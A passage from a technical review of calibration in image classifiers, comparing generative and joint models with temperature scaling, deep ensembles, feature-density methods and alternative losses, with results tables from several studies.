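| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti (autoregressive) | 92% | 58% |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | 57% | 71% |
| Vision transformer, 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |

People have a shape bias of about 96%. The generative classifiers come close to this, but their accuracy is unremarkable. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, is as accurate as Imagen but has a much lower shape bias, and the large vision transformer is more accurate than both. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of generative training.

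Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Imagen's classifier shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. When they blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose steadily from 60%, and its mistakes came to resemble people's mistakes more closely than Imagen's do. Blur can therefore account for Imagen's results without generative training. It is a less obvious explanation for Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received larger images (512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels, respectively).

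*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varied the generative share of training while keeping the architecture and data fixed. The shape bias of its energy-based models rose steadily with that share, and the best hybrids reached almost 70%. So generative training can increase shape bias by itself. But shape is not the only cue that matters, and the Stable Diffusion classifier that Fathi and colleagues tested was still sensitive to backgrounds.

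### Corrupted and deliberately altered images

Joint models have no general advantage on damaged images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their diffusion-based classifier on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier scored 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for a Wide ResNet. Without the noise corruptions, the Wide ResNet did better, scoring 80.2% to the generative classifier's 75.7%. The generative model is trained to remove noise, so its advantage on noisy images is unsurprising. Discriminative networks trained on suitably altered images reached 89 to 92% on the full set of corruptions.

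On ImageNet, Mackowiak and colleagues found that their flows handled corrupted images worse than a ResNet-50 did. They divided each model's error on each type of corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averaged the ratios, so AlexNet scores 100% and lower is better. The ResNet-50 scored 78%, the flow without a density term 83%, and the flow with the largest generative weight 98%.

Small changes designed to cause mistakes are a harsher test. In 2018, two separate studies, by Schott, Rauber and colleagues and by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, found that generative classifiers resisted such changes well on MNIST. This result has not fully held for photographs. On CIFAR-10, such changes always fooled the generative classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, while a discriminative network trained to resist them classified between 67% and 82% of the altered images correctly, depending on the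 kind of change. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that distances between pixel values, which the MNIST models relied on, are meaningful for digits but match human perception poorly for photographs.

Other joint models do somewhat better. Grathwohl and colleagues report that energy-based training makes a classifier more robust, and Yang and colleagues report a further improvement. The ImageNet flows also failed, but only under changes about twice as large as those that made the ResNet-50 fail. Huanran Chen and colleagues reported strong robustness for a diffusion classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). Their method moves the image towards a higher likelihood before classifying it, so the result doesn't show that Bayes' rule alone makes a classifier robust.

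### Does confidence follow accuracy?

A classifier that loses accuracy under shift can stay calibrated if its confidence falls by the right amount, but ordinary classifiers usually become miscalibrated. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts.

A change in the inputs doesn't have to cause this. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, consider shifts that change p(x) but not p(y | x). They prove that calibration carries over from the old data to the new exactly when, for every output s of the classifier f,

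E_old[ p(y | X) | f(X) = s ] = E_new[ p(y | X) | f(X) = s ]

Suppose a classifier gives 70% confidence to two equally common kinds of image, and it is right on 60% of one kind and 80% of the other. It is calibrated overall. If the harder kind grows to 90% of the images, accuracy falls to 62% while confidence stays at 70%. A classifier with the right probability for each image would stay calibrated, so modelling the inputs helps here only if it makes p(y | x) more accurate for individual images.

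Even a joint model that matches the training distribution exactly can become miscalibrated when a cue stops predicting the label. In the toy problem with σ = 0.6 and a core feature of 0.5, such a model gives the positive class a probability of 99.3% if the cue points to it and 64% if the cue points to the negative class. If the cue becomes unrelated to the label, the correct probability is 94% in both cases. The model is then overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and no single temperature can correct both.

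Calibration errors can be very large when the data change. When Dong and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two sets of handwritten digits and tested them on SVHN house numbers, ECE ranged from 62% to 81%. An overconfident classifier with an ECE of 81% is right at most 19% of the time, so its accuracy was also very low. Temperature scaling on the original data still left ECE between 61% and 77%. The paper's own method, which uses unlabelled images from the new source, reduced it to between 22% and 38%. Temperature scaling also failed to help with satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear images gave an ECE of 0.403 under heavy cloud, compared with 0.400 without scaling.

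Changes in the data that are harder to notice can be more misleading. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories and tested them on kinds of animal or object missing from the training set. For example, the correct label for a new species of bird is still "bird". The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, with the temperature fitted on the kinds included in training.

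| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar → new kinds | Average confidence | ECE | ECE on new kinds after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5% → 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Living-17 (animals) | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5% → 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Nonliving-26 (objects) | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4% → 26.5% | 18.7% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3% → 19.3% | 8.3% |

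Su and colleagues also corrupted the familiar images until accuracy fell by the same amount. The network's confidence then dropped by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 points for new kinds of animals.

One of their detectors comes close to testing whether a density can catch these cases. It measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, scaled by the features' covariance, which amounts to fitting a normal distribution to each class. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.47, so it tended to rank new kinds as slightly more familiar than the familiar ones. The network had learned only the broad categories and apparently discarded the differences between kinds. With features from a network pretrained on the standard ImageNet classes, the AUROC on ImageNet rose to 0.75. A density of features can detect only differences that the features preserve, and this test doesn't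 cover models of the image itself.

Very few experiments measure the ECE or NLL of joint models under shift. Nalisnick and colleagues did so in their flight-delay test, but they had no λ = 0 version for comparison. Li and colleagues ran diffusion classifiers on Living-17, one of the datasets in the table above. These classifiers were more accurate on new kinds than discriminative models that were equally accurate on familiar kinds, but Li and colleagues did not measure their calibration.

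Mackowiak and colleagues provide indirect evidence from corrupted ImageNet photographs. Corruption raised the entropy of the class probabilities by 1.51 for the ResNet-50, by 1.58 for the flow without a density term, and by 1.62 to 1.81 for the flows with one. The flows' uncertainty therefore rose more than the ResNet-50's, but their accuracy also fell more, so it is unclear whether the added uncertainty was enough to keep them calibrated.

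Their density check could catch only some of the resulting mistakes. For a flow with a moderate generative weight, its AUROC was 0.95 for detecting images with added noise but 0.31 for images with added snow. The check rated snowy images as more typical than clean ones, so a system that relied on it would usually accept the snowy images and use the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

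## Do simpler methods calibrate a classifier as well?

Someone with an overconfident classifier would normally try simpler methods before training a joint model. Dividing the logits by a constant takes minutes, and averaging several networks only needs more computation. Other methods use an idea from generative modelling without modelling the raw input. If these methods calibrate a classifier as well as a joint model does, calibration alone is a poor reason to model the inputs.

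### One number fitted after training

The neural networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated, unlike those of 2005. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. ECE increased with depth, width, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

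Training curves from Guo and colleagues suggest how overconfidence arises, although the researchers don't claim that these choices cause it. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Late in one run, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse.

*Temperature scaling* corrects this after training. It divides every logit z_k by a temperature T before the softmax:

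p_T(y = k | x) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.98. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.88. The larger logit stays larger, so the predicted class never changes. The user picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the corrections they compared, including some with far more parameters. One of those multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes and can change the predicted class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* proves that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that always preserves the predicted class.

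At the best temperature T, the classifier's average log loss on the held-out examples equals the loss expected if its probabilities were right. T is easy to fit because the loss has a single minimum, as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on those examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which makes every prediction certain. A classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

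A more serious limitation is that the temperature T is the same for every input. A temperature fitted on familiar data did little to improve calibration when digit classifiers were tested on house numbers, or when satellite images were heavily clouded.

### Newer architectures

Networks have changed since 2017, and Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the most recent image classifiers, particularly those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports this only in part. Its pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, had an accuracy of 98.1% and an ECE of about 1%, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy was 86.7% and ECE was about 10%.

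Overconfidence can't fully explain that 10%. The transformer's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 46%. Even if it had been certain of every right answer, its average confidence would have been about 93%, only 6 points above its accuracy, so it must have been underconfident on some inputs. Overconfidence on unfamiliar images remained. When the CIFAR-10 transformer received house numbers from SVHN, its highest class probability averaged about 97%.

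According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, language models, by contrast, are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make their calibration worse.

### Averaging several networks

A *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the class probabilities from several copies of a network, each trained from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to be similar on inputs like the training data and to differ elsewhere, so the average is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In Cao and Zhang's experiment, averaging ten classifiers more than halved the ECE, but training and prediction both took ten times as much computation.

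Ensembles aren't automatically calibrated either. The members may disagree too little on unfamiliar inputs while each is too cautious on familiar ones, and a single temperature can't correct both errors. *JUCAL* therefore fits two constants. If f_m(x) is the list of logits from member m, and f̄(x) is the average over all M members, the corrected probabilities are

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m softmax( [ f̄(x) + c₂ (f_m(x) − f̄(x)) ] / c₁ )

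The constant c₁ is a temperature for the individual members, and c₂ stretches or shrinks their disagreement.

In a two-class problem with a two-member ensemble, both members might put the first logit 1 above the second on an ambiguous but familiar input, giving the ensemble a confidence of 73%. On an unfamiliar input, the gaps might be 5 and 1, giving a confidence of 86%. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3 changes those gaps to 9 and −3, and the confidence falls to 52%. The familiar input stays at 73% because the members agree on it. Reaching 52% with a single temperature on the averaged probabilities would require a temperature of about 19, which would also lower the confidence on the familiar input to 51%.

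The main experiments used fine-tuned language models with 17 to 770 million parameters on six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. The method lowered NLL by up to 15% compared with existing corrections. On most of the 12 datasets, five members with two fitted constants had a lower NLL than 50 members with one temperature, and used about a tenth of the compute per prediction. But the calibration sets were fairly large, so the experiments don't show how well two constants can be estimated from a few hundred labels.

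### A density of features

The next method adds a density to an ordinary classifier without letting it affect the label probabilities. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, start with a residual network trained on cross-entropy, with the spectral normalisation that Cao and Zhang also used. They then pass the training set through the network once more, collect the features z from its last convolutional layer, and compute the mean and covariance of z for each class. This gives a density

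q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z | y)

with one normal distribution per class. At test time, a low q(z) signals epistemic uncertainty, and the user shouldn't trust the prediction. If q(z) is high, the entropy of the softmax measures aleatoric uncertainty. A temperature can correct the softmax without touching the density.

*probly* (2026) still describes this method, alongside an earlier one that uses only the distance to the nearest class centre. That distance alone can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that an ambiguous input may lie between two centres and be far from both, just like an unfamiliar input.

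To test the separation, they built a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly received labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty. When uncertainty was measured by feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, its accuracy never rose far above 50%, presumably because the labels kept going to ambiguous digits, from which it learned little.

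They also compared the method with a single softmax network and an ensemble of five, all based on a Wide ResNet. The ECE figures were measured after temperature scaling, and the AUROC measures detection of images from Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs.

| Training set | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 95.98% | 0.85% | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax and feature density | 95.97% | 0.85% | 0.911 |
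| CIFAR-10 | Five networks | 96.59% | 0.76% | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.26% | 4.62% | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax and feature density | 80.98% | 4.10% | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100 | Five networks | 82.79% | 3.32% | 0.830 |

The density improves detection about as much as four extra networks do. It can't improve calibration, because the label probabilities don't depend on it. The small difference in ECE on CIFAR-100 must come from the modified network or from chance.

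Mukhoti and colleagues kept the two parts separate deliberately. They show that one mixture of class densities may be unable to give both the best density and the best label probabilities. In their illustration, 4% of the points have wrong labels, and normal distributions fitted to points and labels together leave no uncertainty at a point where the labels conflict. This is a direct argument against tying p(y | x) to a density of the wrong form. Their solution applies Minka's construction, with separate parameters, to features.

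The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.517 with VGG-16, an older network without residual connections. The class-centre detector that Su and colleagues tried on new kinds of animals and objects failed similarly.

### Turning a trained network into a density estimator

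Dey and colleagues let the density affect the label probabilities. Their method discards the linear functions that make a ReLU network so confident far from its training data. It places one normal density G_r on each of the network's linear regions r that contains training examples, and uses only the nearest region for a new input. To measure nearness, it counts how often two inputs switch the same units on and off along the paths through the network. The researchers call one minus this share the *geodesic distance*. The density of class y is then

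p(x | y) ≈ (n_ry / n_y) G_r(x) + c

where n_ry is the number of examples of class y in the region, n_y is the total for that class, and c is a small constant. Bayes' rule turns these densities into label probabilities.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, with 1,000 training examples each, and a region holds 90 of the cats and 10 of the dogs. Close to the region's centre, c is negligible and the probability of "cat" is 90%. The probability falls to 83% where G_r is 100 times c and to 52% where G_r equals c, and it approaches 50% further away. The generative classifier in the two-class example had no such constant, so its confidence kept rising far from the data.

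For images, the method works on features from a pretrained encoder. The table shows results for vision transformers on familiar CIFAR-100 images. The last column is for images of house numbers, and gives the average gap between the highest class probability and the probability each class would have under an even split.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Gap on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.72% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
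| Geodesic kernels | 85.46% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid correction | 86.61% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The sigmoid correction fits a simple curve to the network's outputs, much as temperature scaling does. It matched the ECE of the geodesic kernels and kept about one more point of accuracy. On 45 tabular datasets, the two methods were about equally well calibrated on familiar data. The kernels were clearly better only on unfamiliar inputs. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced the gap on images of house numbers from 0.87 to 0.01.

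This pattern follows from the formula. All classes share the same G_r, so it cancels near the training data, and the label probabilities are the class shares in the region. On familiar inputs, the method therefore works like the binning that Zadrozny and Elkan used for naive Bayes. The density matters only where it is small enough to be comparable to c. The method also needs labelled data for calibration. Dey and colleagues reserved 30% of the training data for this in every method they compared. They did not test plain temperature scaling.

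### Changing only the training

A generative model can also help when it is used only during training. In *Regularising Deep Networks using Deep Generative Models*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) trained one on a classifier's internal values and randomly replaced some of those values with samples from the model. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this made small networks more accurate and better calibrated than dropout or weight decay did. They didn't compare it with temperature scaling.

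Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, avoid a generative model altogether. They start from Bayes' rule, p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y), and drop p(x) because it doesn't depend on the classifier. They estimate p(y) by averaging the classifier's own outputs over a batch of training examples. The loss for example i is then, up to a constant,

− log [ p(y_i | x_i) / Σ_j p(y_i | x_j) ]

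where the sum covers the whole batch. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of a cat and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for the other three pictures in the batch. The ratio is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Halving all four probabilities leaves it unchanged, so the network is rewarded for giving "cat" a higher probability on cats than on other pictures.

With unlimited data and the average taken over the whole distribution, the true p(y | x) has the lowest loss under a mild condition. It is enough, for example, that each class has some input for which its probability exceeds one half. Cross-entropy has the same guarantee, so any advantage over it must come from limited data. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 2,000 or 5,000 images. Mini-ImageNet has 100 of the ImageNet classes. *Focal loss* is a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples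 the network already classifies well.

| Training set | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, new loss | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss | ECE, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 84.1% | 85.2% | 7.8% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 72.5% | 76.6% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 50.4% | 51.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 31.2% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 25.9% | 22.3% |
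| Mini-ImageNet, 5,000 | 41.9% | 43.7% | 23.0% | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 2,000 | 24.9% | 27.8% | 32.9% | 30.4% | 23.8% |

The new loss had the lowest ECE of six losses in five of the six settings, but its ECE of 7 to 24% is still poor. If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. For CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images, that is 87.3% under both losses, so the whole improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. For Mini-ImageNet with 5,000 images, average confidence fell from 65% to 57%, which is a real change in calibration.

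Zhan and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the denominator, which removes the reward for raising a class's probability on every image at once. This explanation is incomplete, because the loss still rewards a network for raising the probability of "cat" towards 100% on the training cats and lowering it towards zero elsewhere. They also left out temperature scaling, arguing that a held-out set would use up scarce labels. But 200 of 2,000 labels would be enough to estimate the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to within about 3 points and correct most of a 15-point error.

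### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Five differences can make a joint model look better calibrated when modelling the inputs isn't the cause.

- Accuracy: fewer mistakes lower the ECE of an overconfident classifier even if its confidence doesn't change. This probably accounts for part of the gains that Yang and colleagues and He and colleagues reported.
- Architecture: the best baseline is the same network without the density term. Nalisnick and colleagues, Ardizzone and colleagues, and Mackowiak and colleagues all included one.
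- Regularisation: the plain network of d'Hondt and colleagues had no protection against overfitting, and the flows of Mackowiak and colleagues had label smoothing as well as a density term.
- Held-out labels: if one model gets a fitted temperature, the other should too. On the small tables, d'Hondt and colleagues fitted one only for the diffusion models. Nalisnick and colleagues fitted none, and a temperature would probably have removed much of the error of the cross-entropy networks that Piland and colleagues compared with JEM.
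- Compute: in the time that Piland and colleagues needed to train one JEM, they could have trained an ensemble of eleven ordinary classifiers.

He and colleagues came closest to meeting these conditions, and in their experiments joint training helped about as much as temperature scaling did.

JEM's successors can be compared only roughly with temperature scaling, because the figures come from studies that used different networks and training methods. On CIFAR-10, the temperature-scaled softmax of Mukhoti and colleagues had an ECE of 0.85%, compared with 2.04% for the best successor at the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 4.62%, compared with 3.3% for JEM++, which was about 6 points less accurate. These comparisons are inconclusive, but they don't show a general advantage for joint training.

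### What a joint model offers in return

A joint model needs no held-out labels to correct its confidence, which matters when every label requires a biopsy or an expert. This advantage is limited because most hybrid models have a generative weight that someone has to choose, usually by trial on held-out data that could also be used to fit a temperature for a simpler classifier.

Besides classifying, a single joint model can generate samples and estimate density, which would require extra models alongside a discriminative classifier. This is convenient for users who want all three. But d'Hondt and colleagues found that a separate classifier and generator were usually at least as good as the best joint model, and the density of raw images doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar ones.

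A joint model's ability to learn from unlabelled inputs is harder for simpler methods to replace. Ordinary cross-entropy and temperature scaling do not use these inputs, and in the JEM experiment with 4,000 labels, unlabelled images noticeably improved calibration. Discriminative classifiers can also use such images, for example by training to keep predictions stable when an image changes slightly. A convincing test would train both kinds of model on the same labelled and unlabelled images and fit a temperature for each.
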